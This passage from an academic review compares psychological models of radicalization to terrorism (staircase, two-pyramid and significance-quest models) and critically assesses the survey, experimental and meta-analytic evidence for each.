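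The models also disagree about personality. Borum, Moghaddam and Wiktorowicz attribute radicalization to circumstances, whereas in the other two models some people may be more susceptible from the start. King and Taylor think that psychologists have neglected susceptibility, and cite a follow-up to the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which student volunteers playing guards became abusive. Researchers reprinted the original newspaper advertisement alongside a version without the words "prison life". People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, narcissism and preference for social hierarchy. Personality may likewise affect who starts up the staircase, although answering an advertisement is very different from joining a terrorist group.

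King and Taylor could not name one model as more accurate than the others. They judged multi-stage models practically impossible to test as a whole, because a researcher would have to confirm that a person went through every stage in the right order. *Comparative Analysis of Theoretical Models of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Pokrajčić and Marinić-Kuliš, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. It fits the four stages of Borum's model to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. The paper's text and table put the first two stages in opposite orders, and Kaczynski's story fits both. Almost any bomber who blames someone will fit the model, and the paper does not consider people who felt the same blame but built no bombs. Borum does not claim that everyone goes through these stages, and wrote in a review for the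 US government that people become terrorists in different ways and for different reasons.

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko object more specifically, in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), that the model treats the move from the third floor to the fourth as just one more step, although it is the move from radical opinion to radical action. They say much the same of Wiktorowicz's last stage and of Silber and Bhatt's. They add that Silber and Bhatt do not explain why a person in crisis would turn to religion rather than socialism or nationalism, or would prefer a violent form of Salafi Islam to the more common form that withdraws from politics.

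### Evidence for the floors and for the stairs

In a thesis, Lygre searched two databases for evidence on each floor of Moghaddam's model. Lygre, Eid and colleagues then published a critical review of the model, *Terrorism as a process* (2011). In both works, most of the individual processes have empirical support, but the transitions between floors have little or none.

The thesis reports good general support for relative deprivation, dividing people into "us" and "them", dehumanization, and conformity and obedience. Getting around the inhibition against killing also has some support. In American prisons, Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that staff who carried out executions were more likely than other staff to justify them morally, deny personal responsibility and dehumanize the condemned. Moral engagement had the weakest basis, because Lygre found no studies of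 how people become morally committed to such a group. Lygre found only four studies of displaced aggression, the newest from 1963, and one of them had failed to show the effect. However, Lygre missed a meta-analysis by Amy Marcus-Newhall and colleagues (2000), which found that displaced aggression is a reliable phenomenon.

Almost none of this research involved terrorists. The exception was research on indoctrination, which Lygre placed on the fourth floor and two reviews linked to suicide attacks. One of the reviews, by Ellen Townsend, concluded that organizations indoctrinate people after choosing them for an attack, to strengthen their resolve. This fits a late stage of the climb but doesn't explain how they got there.

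Lygre looked for evidence of the transitions by searching for studies that linked a process on one floor with a process on the next. The search returned six articles, but only one was relevant. For that article, Birt and Dion surveyed 74 gay men and lesbians in Toronto in the 1980s and found that those who felt more deprived also felt less in control and supported militant action more. The survey cannot show that deprivation came first. The search found no relevant studies of the other four transitions.

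Lygre infers that the staircase may be the wrong metaphor. The top three floors add to the doubt because they all involve the same processes: attachment to the organization, division into "us" and "them", and the weakening of inhibitions. They differ only in degree, so it is hard to say what would move someone from one to the next. Lygre suggests an alternative based on a well-known puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with radiation. One strong ray would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, so the doctor aims many weak rays from different directions, which do damage only where they meet. Similarly, several independent influences might produce terrorism when they coincide, in no particular order. Hafez and Mullins prefer the image of a jigsaw puzzle, for which researchers have the pieces but not the picture on the box.

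The evidence against the staircase model is weaker than it may appear. Lygre searched for exact phrases and excluded case studies, so the six results mostly show that hardly anyone had looked, not that people skip floors. Evidence of skipping has to come from studies of offenders' lives. *Beyond binary*, which uses closed-source data on people involved in terrorism, allows that some move backward, skip steps or hold several roles at once.

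### A framework or a timetable

Moghaddam defends the staircase as a general framework for sorting existing findings and identifying gaps, not a formal model to test against rivals. By that standard it has worked, since Lygre drew the questions for a search from its floors. Critics also differ over how strict a claim it makes. King and Taylor compare it to a decision tree, in which a person's reaction on each floor may or may not lead upward. Lygre reads it as claiming that completing the process on one floor is both necessary and sufficient for reaching the next. That reading is too strong, because it implies that everyone who feels deprived will climb, and Moghaddam's main point about the ground floor is that most people stay there.

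Lygre replies that a theory exempt from testing is of little use for explaining or predicting terrorism. The defence also weakens Moghaddam's advice to governments, because reform on the ground floor will keep people from the top only if those who get there started at the bottom with a grievance. Some of the men in Sageman's research joined militant groups through relatives and friends and adopted the ideology afterwards, so fairer government might not have kept them out.

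## The pyramid models: many mechanisms, driven by conflict between groups

In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*, Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2008) described twelve mechanisms that can move people toward political violence. Their account has no fixed order, so it allows for recruits who join before they believe. They argued that radicalization comes more from the dynamics of conflict between groups than from the psychology of individuals.

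They pictured terrorists as the top of a pyramid. The base is everyone who shares the terrorists' goals, which in Northern Ireland meant everyone who wanted the British out. Each higher level contains fewer people, who hold more extreme beliefs, feel more strongly and sacrifice more.

Economists would expect hardly anyone to move up the pyramid. A successful campaign benefits the whole group, including those who took no part, so a self-interested sympathizer should leave the risks to others. McCauley and Moskalenko think small groups overcome this problem because members know who took part and can reward or shame one another. A larger organization helps but isn't necessary. For example, the men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 apparently organized themselves and were not an al-Qaeda cell.

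### Twelve mechanisms at three levels

McCauley and Moskalenko class ten of the twelve mechanisms as reactive, meaning that people identify with a group and respond to what they see as a threat to it. They call the other two, the slippery slope and extremity shift, more autonomous.

| Level | Mechanism | What people respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal victimization | Harm to themselves or people they love |
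| Individual | Political grievance | Harm to a group or cause they care about |
| Individual | Slippery slope (autonomous) | Their own earlier acts |
| Individual | Love | State action against friends and partners |
| Group | Extremity shift (autonomous) | Arguments and rivalry for acceptance within the group |
| Group | Isolation and threat | An enemy that endangers a cut-off group |
| Group | Competition for supporters | Rival groups with the same cause |
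| Group | Condensation | State repression |
| Group | Fissioning | Dissent within the group |
| Mass public | Jujitsu politics | An outside attack or a state's overreaction |
| Mass public | Hate | An enemy who comes to seem less than human |
| Mass public | Martyrdom | A death for the cause |

Andrei Zhelyabov, a leader of the Russian terrorist organization People's Will, is an example of personal victimization. A landowner raped his aunt and the police ignored it. His university expelled him for joining a protest about arbitrary grading, and he spent four months in jail for sending a friendly note to an imprisoned friend. He went on to help plan the bombing that killed Tsar Alexander II. McCauley and Moskalenko doubt that injuries like these lead to terrorism unless the victim sees them as part of the suffering of a whole people.

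People can have a political grievance without having been harmed themselves. John Allen Muhammad, who killed ten people around Washington in 2002 with a younger accomplice, apparently acted over the treatment of black Americans. In some cases personal and political grievance are impossible to separate. Matt Hale led a white supremacist group, and the Illinois bar refused him a law licence because of his racism. He later went to prison for soliciting the murder of a federal judge, and nobody knows what he would have done if the bar had given him the licence.

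On the slippery slope, each small act makes the next, more extreme act easier to take or justify. A recruit carries a message, later acts as a lookout, then delivers a weapon, and may never face a single moment of decision. Through love, groups recruit the friends, siblings and partners of existing members. Secret organizations prefer these recruits because they are less likely to inform. McCauley and Moskalenko's *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization* reports that Sophia Perovskaya at first objected to violence but took part in assassination attempts out of loyalty to her lover, Zhelyabov. In Italy and West Germany, whole circles of friends sometimes voted to go underground together.

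McCauley and Moskalenko call group polarization "extremity shift". Their political example is the Weather Underground, an American anti-war group of the 1970s whose members competed to be the most radical. Isolation and threat strengthen these pressures. Members of an underground cell depend on one another for their lives, as soldiers in a platoon do, and have nobody else to consult about right and wrong.

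Groups with the same cause may also compete for the same supporters. The Armenian Secret Army for the Liberation of Armenia won support among Armenians abroad by attacking Turks while older organizations only talked about retribution. One of those organizations then set up its own terrorist group. Supporters can also restrain a group. When the IRA hit targets its sympathizers would not accept, it apologized and chose its targets more narrowly for a time.

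Condensation begins when a state represses a protest movement. Most protesters decide that the risk is too high and go home. The few who remain are the most committed, and many have friends who are dead or in prison, so they escalate. The state responds more harshly, and more people leave. This can leave a tiny group that goes underground, as happened with the Red Brigades in Italy and the Red Army Faction in West Germany. Volker Speitel, who supported the Red Army Faction's prisoners, said that the death of one of them on hunger strike and his own decision to take up arms "were one and the same thing".

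Fissioning occurs because a group under threat demands agreement, and a minority of two or more can resist that demand. The minority may leave, as in the IRA's repeated splits, or the other members may kill them. In 1972 the Japanese police found the dismembered bodies of at least a dozen members of the United Red Army at the group's hideout.

The remaining three mechanisms affect whole populations. In jujitsu politics, terrorists provoke a state into a response that also hurts sympathizers who had taken no action. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda predicted in a 2001 memoir that attacks on American homes would make the United States either give up its aims in Muslim countries or enter them and so set off jihad. McCauley and Moskalenko note that support for radical Islam grew in Muslim countries after the invasion of Iraq. They also think that the attacks of 11 September radicalized Americans,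 who rallied behind the president and became less tolerant of dissent.

People can hate an enemy without having suffered personal loss. About half of American soldiers in the Second World War favoured wiping out the whole Japanese nation after victory, and those still training in the United States were more likely to favour it than those who had fought. Martyrdom makes a cause more credible because people rarely suspect someone who dies for it of lying for gain. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981. Voters elected several hunger strikers to the British or Irish parliament, and many observers think the strike revived the IRA.

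### How much depends on conflict

The fact that ten of the twelve mechanisms are reactive supports the main thesis less than it seems to. Love is only loosely reactive, since Perovskaya followed a partner and didn't need a threat to her group to do it. Fissioning often grows out of rivalry for status, which McCauley and Moskalenko treat as autonomous when it produces an extremity shift. The number of mechanisms also doesn't show how many people each one affects. If most recruits came in by the slippery slope, conflict would explain less than individual psychology, even with ten reactive mechanisms on the list. The 2008 paper illustrates the mechanisms with historical cases but gives no figures for how often each occurs.

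The wartime surveys are better evidence because they separate identification with a nation from personal injury. Soldiers with less experience of the enemy were more punitive than those with more, although combat may have changed the experienced soldiers in ways unrelated to injury.

McCauley and Moskalenko later added mechanisms that fit the thesis less well because they don't require a threat to a group. One is the search for status and thrills. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, later the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, was a petty criminal who rose in a prison gang by beating his rivals. He took up jihadist ideology only after going to Afghanistan to fight. Another is unfreezing, in which bereavement, migration or the loss of a job cuts a person's social ties and leaves them open to new friends and ideas.

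In *Interview with Prof. Clark McCauley* (Journal of Terrorism and Radicalization Studies, 2025), McCauley still describes terrorism as one tactic in a conflict between groups, and says researchers need as much data on governments' responses as on terrorist attacks.

### From one pyramid to two

The single pyramid put sympathy with terrorists near the base and terrorist attacks at the apex, so it placed opinion and action on a single scale. McCauley (2020) admits in *The ABC Model* that this conflated the two. Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) had already rejected the idea that people must pass through every level in *Measuring Political Mobilization*. A personal loss, or an invitation from a loved one, could take someone straight from the base to the apex. But a single pyramid still implied that the people who act are the most extreme of those who believe.

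From 2010, McCauley, Moskalenko and several colleagues used two pyramids. McCauley and Moskalenko gave the fullest statement of the model in 2017, presenting it as an answer to Horgan and other critics who complained that the word "radicalization" merged ideas with actions.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | Feels a personal moral obligation to take up violence | Terrorist: illegal action that targets civilians |
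| Third | Justifier: thinks violence for the cause is right | Radical: illegal action for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizer: believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Activist: legal action for the cause |
| Base | Neutral: does not care about the cause | Inert: does nothing for the cause |

The model places sympathy and justification on the opinion pyramid and violence on a separate action pyramid, so violence is not the next step after justification. A person can feel obliged to fight and do nothing, or plant bombs with hardly any political opinions. People can also skip levels within either pyramid, going up or down. McCauley and Moskalenko justify the separation with an estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, and with cases of people who acted before they believed.

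In 2017 McCauley and Moskalenko also gave the two pyramids different causes. They attributed radicalization of action to the individual and group mechanisms, and radicalization of opinion to the mass mechanisms. By 2025 McCauley thought the mass mechanisms could also move individuals and groups to act.

Polls can track the opinion pyramid. In internet polls of American Muslims that McCauley cites, the share who saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam fell from 47% in January 2016 to 30% in June, but the share who thought violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified fell only from 10% to 8%. A government that tracked only sympathy, the first measure, would have thought radical opinion was falling fast.

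Lone attackers are harder for the model to explain, because nobody recruits them and their opinions seem to lead directly to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko distinguish two types. Some are isolated and mentally troubled, like Kaczynski, and may be escaping loneliness or seeking status as much as pursuing a cause. Others are sociable people with unusually strong sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with fake anthrax letters, turned to radical action while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. In 2017 McCauley and Moskalenko conceded that this second type challenges their model, but in 2025 McCauley said that lone attackers are no challenge, because grievance and the search for status can be enough. But if a grievance about abortion is enough, radical opinion sometimes leads to violence, at least when combined with strong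 emotion.

James Khalil, John Horgan and Martine Zeuthen proposed a similar separation in their 2019 Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) model. Their graph puts sympathy for ideologically justified violence on one axis and involvement in it on the other. McCauley grants that a single point on the graph neatly shows where someone stands on both, but objects that the model offers no way to measure either.

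Separating opinion from action also means that a government might try to move people down the action pyramid even if their opinions stay the same. McCauley reports that British parole officers who supervise people convicted of terrorism-related offences have this goal, and have found it useful to stop disputing grievances. They concede that Western forces do terrible things in Muslim countries, then ask whether bombing civilians helps anyone there. McCauley calls this approach promising, but its effectiveness still needs testing.

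### Measuring readiness to act

Moskalenko and McCauley built the Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales to test an idea popular with American officials. The US State Department had described a "conveyor belt" that turns aggrieved people into extremists and moves them by stages into terrorist networks. On that view, a group such as Hizb ut-Tahrir, which wants a global caliphate but does not use violence, supplies recruits to al-Qaeda. But such a group might equally compete with al-Qaeda and keep potential recruits away from it.

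People who take the test name the group that matters most to them and then rate eight statements. Four concern legal action, such as giving money to an organization that fights for the group's rights or travelling an hour to a rally. The other four concern illegal or violent action, such as continuing to support the organization if it sometimes resorts to violence or attacking police officers seen beating members of the group. Averaging each set of four gives an activism score and a radicalism score.

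Moskalenko and McCauley gave their activism and radicalism scales, eight questions in total, to 140 American students, to 146 students in Kyiv shortly after the mass protests of Ukraine's Orange Revolution, and to a representative panel of American adults. They reasoned that if radicalism were just a stronger form of activism, the answers should form one dimension. In all three studies they formed two, and the two scales correlated at 0.37 to 0.57. Students who rated their country as more important to them scored higher on activism but not on radicalism.

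| Who answered, and about which group | Intended activism: share also intending radicalism | Intended radicalism: share also intending activism |
|---|---|---|
| American students, group closest to them | 17% | 94% (16 of 17) |
| Ukrainian students, their country | 11% (5 of 46) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| Ukrainian students, their political party | 33% (5 of 15) | 63% (5 of 8) |
| American adults, group they cared about most | 16% (22 of 137) | 73% (22 of 30) |

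Most people who intended activism did not intend radicalism, so activism does not lead everyone to radicalism. The evidence on whether radicals start as activists is mixed. All 26 American adults who reported past illegal action had also taken legal action. Moskalenko and McCauley concluded from the Ukrainian results that some people come to radicalism without activism, but that conclusion rests on seven students.

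The American figures also support a milder version of the conveyor belt, in which activism is a risk factor for radicalism. Of the adults who intended activism, 16% also intended radicalism, compared with fewer than 4% of the rest. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, likewise puts activism intentions in its top tier of factors. Even if activism and radicalism are separate dimensions, a person can still move from one to the other, and surveying each person once cannot show whether that happened.

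Another Ukrainian result does not fit easily with the 2008 thesis. Students' readiness for activism on behalf of their country correlated only moderately with their readiness for activism on behalf of their party (r = 0.47), but for radicalism the correlation was much stronger (r = 0.81). One interpretation is that some people are generally disposed to illegal action, whatever the cause, which would make individual psychology more important than the thesis implies. Moskalenko and McCauley suggest instead that people cross a threshold, perhaps because of how a state responds to them, and are then ready to act for any cause they identify with. The study could not show which explanation is right.

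Later researchers have translated the scales into several languages and usually found the same two dimensions. Opozda-Suder, Łopatkiewicz and Michel (2025), in *The Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales (ARIS)*, tested a Polish version on 767 students. Pavlović, Moskalenko and McCauley (2022), in *Two classes of political activists*, looked for types of respondent among 530 American undergraduates and 670 prisoners. The types resembled the lower three levels of the action pyramid, except that activists split into moderate and strong groups and some people fell into a mixed type. Radicals made up 12% of the students and 20% of the prisoners, and radical prisoners were more likely than other prisoners to belong to a gang.

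All these studies measure what people say they would do, and their questions assume that everyone has a group to fight for. *The imprisonment-extremism nexus* used the scales to survey prisoners before and after release. In prison, 15% said that no group was most important to them, and after release 25% did, so the researchers could not track these people's intentions. The method therefore leaves out people with no strong loyalty, including some who might be drawn in by a desire for status or by loneliness.

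### A list or a model

Moskalenko and McCauley now include unfreezing among their twelve mechanisms (*Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism*, 2026). *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) keeps both pyramids and adds frames, which McCauley prefers to "ideology" because they are easier to define and measure. A diagnostic frame identifies an injustice and who is to blame, and a prognostic frame says what to do about it. Activists and terrorists often share a diagnosis but disagree about the remedy. The chapter also calls for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, since that belief can encourage or discourage violence.

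The main objection is that a list of pathways is not a model unless it specifies when each one operates. When a state represses a protest movement, the result is condensation if most protesters go home and jujitsu politics if thousands of new supporters join them. Either result fits the account afterwards, but the account doesn't predict which will happen. McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledged in 2008 that researchers had not studied well why some protesters escalate while others quit. The list is also inconsistent. McCauley told the Journal of Terrorism and Radicalization Studies that there are twelve mechanisms and then named fourteen, counting group isolation.

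McCauley and Moskalenko answer that there is no single path for a model to describe. In 2008 they wrote that one theory was unlikely to cover everything that leads people to radical action, and that every terrorist's history they knew of involved several mechanisms. McCauley now says that no two terrorists follow the same path, because the number and order of mechanisms differ from person to person.

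That is a good reply to anyone who wants a single sequence of stages, but it does not answer the objection. Heart disease has no single path either, and doctors can still estimate how much smoking adds to the risk. The 2017 paper offers part of a better answer. It distinguishes five ways of reaching terrorist action: acting alone, joining a violent group, volunteering to such a group as a suicide bomber, turning violent as a small isolated group, and turning violent as a faction of a larger movement. McCauley and Moskalenko predict that the group mechanisms will be stronger in the last two than in the others, which researchers could test against case histories.

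## The significance quest: extremism as a way to matter

McCauley and Moskalenko treat grievance, love and the search for status as separate routes to political violence. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues see them as versions of one motive. In their theory, people turn to violent extremism because they want to matter, and because the beliefs and people around them present violence as a way to do so.

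Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, define the need for significance as the desire for social worth, which means having dignity and earning respect from the people whose opinion one values. They consider this need universal among humans and think evolution favoured it because groups reward members who serve them. Social worth can differ from self-esteem. A suffragette, for example, could think well of herself while society gave her little respect, and in this theory the lack of respect moves people to act.

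### How the need takes over

Hardly anyone seeks significance all the time. Kruglanski and colleagues describe three things that arouse the need. The first is loss, through humiliation, rejection or failure. The second is the threat of loss, as when a man expects to lose his neighbours' respect unless he volunteers to fight. The third is a chance of gain, such as an opportunity to become a hero. This third trigger separates the theory from accounts built on grievance, because it could draw in someone who has suffered no injury. They complain that most writing on terrorism deals almost exclusively with humiliation.

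People normally avoid drastic ways of satisfying one need because their other needs restrain them. Someone angry enough to attack a police station usually also wants to stay alive, keep a job and see their children. Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent radicalism and the psychology of prepossession*, argues that extremism of every kind begins when one need grows strong enough to inhibit the rest. A person desperate for money might take a dangerous job, neglect a family or rob a bank. In violent extremism the dominant need is significance, and the person gives little weight to the consequences of violence. Such imbalances are usually brief in other animals, but Kruglanski thinks they can last for years in humans because a set of beliefs and a circle of trusted people sustain them.

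### Need, narrative and network

People who want to matter have to learn what earns respect, which differs between groups. The 3N model therefore adds two elements to the need to matter. The narrative is the shared story about which values are worth defending, who threatens them and what a worthy person does about it. The network is the group of people who vouch for the narrative and respect those who live up to it. Depending on the narrative and network, the same need might lead someone to join the Marines, run for office or volunteer for a suicide attack.

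Kruglanski and colleagues illustrate the theory with Marwan Abu Abeida, a 20-year-old Iraqi whom a *Time* correspondent interviewed in 2005. Marwan was an ordinary fighter in Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's group for months before he volunteered to become a suicide bomber. After a long wait, he heard that he was on the list. He called that day the happiest of his life and hoped for an important mission.

Marwan's need for significance seems to have come from a chance to gain it, since Kruglanski and colleagues' account includes no humiliation or failure. The narrative presented a bomber's death as a triumph. The network made volunteers wait for a place on its list, so being selected was an honour. The wish to go on living, which would normally outweigh all this, no longer influenced him. But Marwan also prayed for many American casualties, so hatred of an occupying army would explain much of the same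 story. He was also speaking to a foreign journalist, which gave him a reason to sound happy.

Experiments give better evidence that the network sets the direction. In one reported by Kruglanski and colleagues, Pontus Leander's team asked Dutch adults how much their friends and family valued volunteering, then blocked some participants from reaching a goal. Frustrated participants whose friends and family valued volunteering became the most willing to help refugees. In another, Americans read that college-educated people either supported or opposed military intervention in Syria, and frustration moved them toward whichever view they had read about. A simple theory in which frustration causes aggression would not predict that it makes some people more charitable or more opposed to war.

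### Evidence from offenders and militants

In the largest study of real offenders on this question, *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016) analysed 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States, some violent and some not. Economic loss, such as failure at work, and social loss, such as rejection in relationships, each predicted violence separately. Having radicalized friends also raised the likelihood of violence, but having radicalized family members did not.

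Everyone in that sample had already broken the law for a cause, so the results can help show which extremists use violence, but not whether failure turns ordinary people into extremists. Some of the losses may also have resulted from the extremism, since employers often dismiss people with violent opinions and partners often leave them.

David Webber and colleagues studied detained members of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka until 2009, and found that those who felt less significant were more supportive of armed struggle. Among suspected members of the Abu Sayyaf Group in a Philippine jail, those who felt less significant held stronger fundamentalist beliefs. These correlations don't show which came first, but Webber's team also ran an experiment in which they asked some American students to recall being humiliated. Democrats who did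 so then endorsed extreme Democratic positions more strongly, and Republicans extreme Republican ones, though a stronger partisan opinion is a long way from armed struggle. Webber's team explained the link between insignificance and extremism by the need for closure, a desire for definite answers. People seeking significance wanted closure more, and this made extreme views more attractive to them and moderate views less so.

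The 3N model also implies that the need for significance should matter more among people whose network approves of violence. Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*, using four surveys that each compared people in more and less radical settings. In Sri Lanka, they surveyed 178 former Tigers and 157 Tamils who had never joined. In Morocco, they went door to door and questioned 130 people in Casablanca and 130 in Tetouan, a city where terrorists have recruited heavily. In two Indonesian surveys, of 379 and 324 people, they compared members of moderate Muslim organizations, Islamist groups that wanted a religious state but rejected violence, and jihadist groups that accepted it.

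They measured two forms of the quest. For the personal form, people reported how often they felt worthless, ashamed or humiliated. For the collective form, they rated statements such as "I will never be satisfied until Tamils get the recognition they deserve." The table shows how many points support for violence rose with each one-point rise in one quest score, holding the other constant.

| Who answered | Collective quest | Personal quest |
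|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka: Tamils who never joined the Tigers | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| Sri Lanka: former Tigers | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Morocco: Casablanca | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Morocco: Tetouan | 1.06 | −0.17 |
| Indonesia, first survey: moderates | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Indonesia, first survey: Islamists | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Indonesia, first survey: jihadists | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Indonesia, second survey: moderates | 0.42 | 0.28 |
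| Indonesia, second survey: Islamists | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Indonesia, second survey: jihadists | 0.41 | 0.63 |

In the first three surveys, the collective quest was more strongly associated with support for violence in the radical setting, as the model implies. The personal quest was more strongly associated with it in the less radical setting, and in Tetouan people who felt more worthless supported violence slightly less. In the second Indonesian survey, however, the collective quest mattered equally among moderates and jihadists, and the personal quest mattered most among jihadists. Jasko and colleagues suggest that those jihadists no longer separated their own standing from that of Muslims in general, but they thought of this explanation only after seeing the data.

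The strong results for the collective quest are only ambiguous support for Kruglanski's theory. A person who is angry that Tamils lack the recognition they deserve has a political grievance, which McCauley and Moskalenko's account explains just as well. Questions about feeling worthless come closer to measuring an individual need to matter, and they had the weakest results in most of the radical settings.

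The surveys also cannot establish whether violent groups produce violent views, because people who already hold such views may seek out those groups. The Moroccan comparison reduces this problem, since few people choose a city based on whether militants live there. In Sri Lanka, the "radical" group was made up of former Tigers who had been through a rehabilitation programme and by then supported violence less than their neighbours did.

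In the second Indonesian survey, the jihadists also felt more distant from their friends, family and nation than the moderates did. Among the jihadists, those who felt most distant supported violence the most. We would expect this if a single loyalty had displaced the others, but Jasko and colleagues warn that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

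Two teams have pooled this research, and their headline results look incompatible.

Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *Significance Quest*, combined 42 studies of the 3N model from 17 reports. All four associations they tested with violent extremism were statistically significant. The association was strong for the quest for significance, moderate for narrative and for network, and weak for the need for significance. Here, the need is the shortfall that starts the process, which studies often measure as a loss of significance, and the quest is the motive that follows.

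Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, used broader criteria, including any study that measured a basic psychological need alongside extremist attitudes, intentions or acts. They grouped the needs into belonging, self-esteem, reputation (which includes significance) and self-actualization (which includes meaning and certainty). Across 248 correlations from 75 samples with 30,082 people, the average was r = 0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero.

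| | Da Silva and colleagues | Wood and Hales |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 42 studies of the 3N model | 75 samples, any basic need |
| Feeling short of what one needs | Low positive association | r = 0.09 (reported as −0.09 for having enough) |
| Wanting more of it | Strong positive association | r = 0.21 |
| Overall | All four links significant | r = 0.02, not significant |

The explanation for Wood and Hales's zero lies mostly in how researchers asked their questions. Of the 248 correlations, 178 used measures of satisfaction, such as how far people feel they belong. The other 70 used measures of desire, such as how strongly people want to belong. If unmet needs encourage extremism, satisfaction should correlate negatively with it and desire positively. Wood and Hales found exactly this, so the two sets of results cancelled out. Weighting each figure by its number of correlations gives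 roughly:

(178 × −0.09 + 70 × 0.21) / 248 ≈ −0.01

If the satisfaction measures are reversed, so that a high score means an unmet need in both sets, the average becomes:

(178 × 0.09 + 70 × 0.21) / 248 ≈ 0.12

This calculation is rough because it ignores sample sizes, but it suggests that the data contain a small association with unmet need, and that the zero comes from averaging two scales that run in opposite directions. The same split appeared for reputation, the category closest to significance. Overall, reputation had no reliable link with extremism, but people who felt less respected and people who wanted respect more both tended to be more extreme.

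Both meta-analyses find that feeling short of respect or belonging predicts extremism weakly, and that wanting more of it predicts extremism better. Kruglanski's theory can explain the difference, because loss is only one way to arouse the quest and many people who suffer a loss do not respond by craving recognition. Another explanation, less favorable to the theory, is that some measures of the quest may partly measure extremism itself. People who demand recognition for their group are already close to taking a political position, which would strengthen the correlation even if the motive did not cause extremism. Da Silva and colleagues found that the strength of the associations depended on how researchers measured or manipulated the variables, but not on whom they sampled.

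Their systematic review, *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, covered 84 studies from 31 reports and found that researchers measured every part of the model in very different ways. It counted 74 studies with findings that confirmed the theory's predictions and 29 with findings that contradicted them. The links from the quest to extremism and from narrative to extremism were fairly consistent. The evidence was inconsistent for the link from loss of significance to extremism, which is what most people have in mind when they say that humiliation breeds terrorism. The evidence on whether networks are associated with extremism was also inconsistent.

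Even the better-supported associations leave most of the variation unexplained, since an r of 0.21 corresponds to about 4% of it. Wood and Hales also estimated that the true correlation could range from −0.44 to 0.48 across populations. When they sorted the studies by ideology, higher scores on the need measures went with more Islamist extremism (r = 0.19) and less far-left extremism (r = −0.21). Both figures again combine measures of need satisfaction with measures of desire, so they do not show how unmet needs relate to either ideology. The contrast may reflect the ideologies or only a different mix of the two kinds of measure. Only three studies clearly focused on far-right extremism, the most frequent source of attacks in the United States.

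Almost none of this research measures violence. Only 2 of Wood and Hales's 248 correlations used a measure of behaviour, the number of people killed. The rest measured attitudes, support, intentions or willingness to join a group, and 218 came from samples with no known extremists, such as students. The two meta-analyses are therefore evidence about radicalization of opinion, and the study of American offenders remains better evidence about action.

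### Ideology and social ties as one thing

In *Socioideology*, Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) reduce the three elements to two. They keep the need for significance as the dominant factor and merge narrative and network into a "socioideology", a set of beliefs that a group shares. They argue that narrative and network cannot be separated in practice, because beliefs carry no prestige unless someone respects them and a group without shared beliefs has little hold on its members. The stronger the need for significance, the more socioideologies a person finds attractive, including violent ones and ones that contradict each other.

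Ellenberg and Kruglanski want to explain recent trends that do not fit the older model well, including younger offenders, attackers who act alone and people who radicalize online. Abdesalem Lassoued, for example, acted alone when he shot dead two Swedish football fans in Brussels in 2023. He said the Islamic State had inspired him, but he acted without its direction. Other attackers mix ideologies. Before Frank James shot ten people on the New York subway in 2022, he posted videos that combined incoherent homophobic and antisemitic ideas. However, James had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, which makes it harder to explain his attack by a normal need for respect.

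The revision began with failed experiments in Ellenberg's (2025) dissertation, *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization*, which set out to learn when narrative matters more than network. In the first four experiments, participants read one message that used their own values to urge them either to vote in the 2024 American election or to boycott it. A second message told them that a community which shared their concerns favoured the opposite. Ellenberg expected ambitious people to follow their values, and a large or prestigious community to pull people toward its own choice. The data supported none of the planned hypotheses, either in these experiments or in four further studies that used different questions and methods. The eight studies had 1,540 participants in total.

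Ellenberg reports this openly and built the new model from exploratory analyses of the same data. A substantial minority of participants said they were likely both to vote and to boycott the election, and people with higher ambition scores were more likely to say so. Ellenberg interprets this as people with a strong need for significance trying every available route to it. But people who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says would also score high on ambition, voting and boycotting. Analysts who search data after their predictions fail will usually find some pattern, so the new hypotheses need to be tested on new data. The 2026 article cites literature, reports a limited set of exploratory regressions on the European Values Study, a public survey, and leaves direct tests to future research.

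There is also some evidence against merging narrative and network. If the two could not be separated, they should relate to extremism in much the same way, yet the systematic review found consistent results for narrative and inconsistent ones for network. Researchers may have measured networks badly, but earlier research also describes people who followed friends or lovers into a violent group and adopted its ideology afterwards, which suggests that the two can be separate in life, at least for a while. Ellenberg answers that a network which prescribes something new has created a new narrative. That makes the claim true by definition, so no finding could disprove it.

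### Can so broad a need predict anything?

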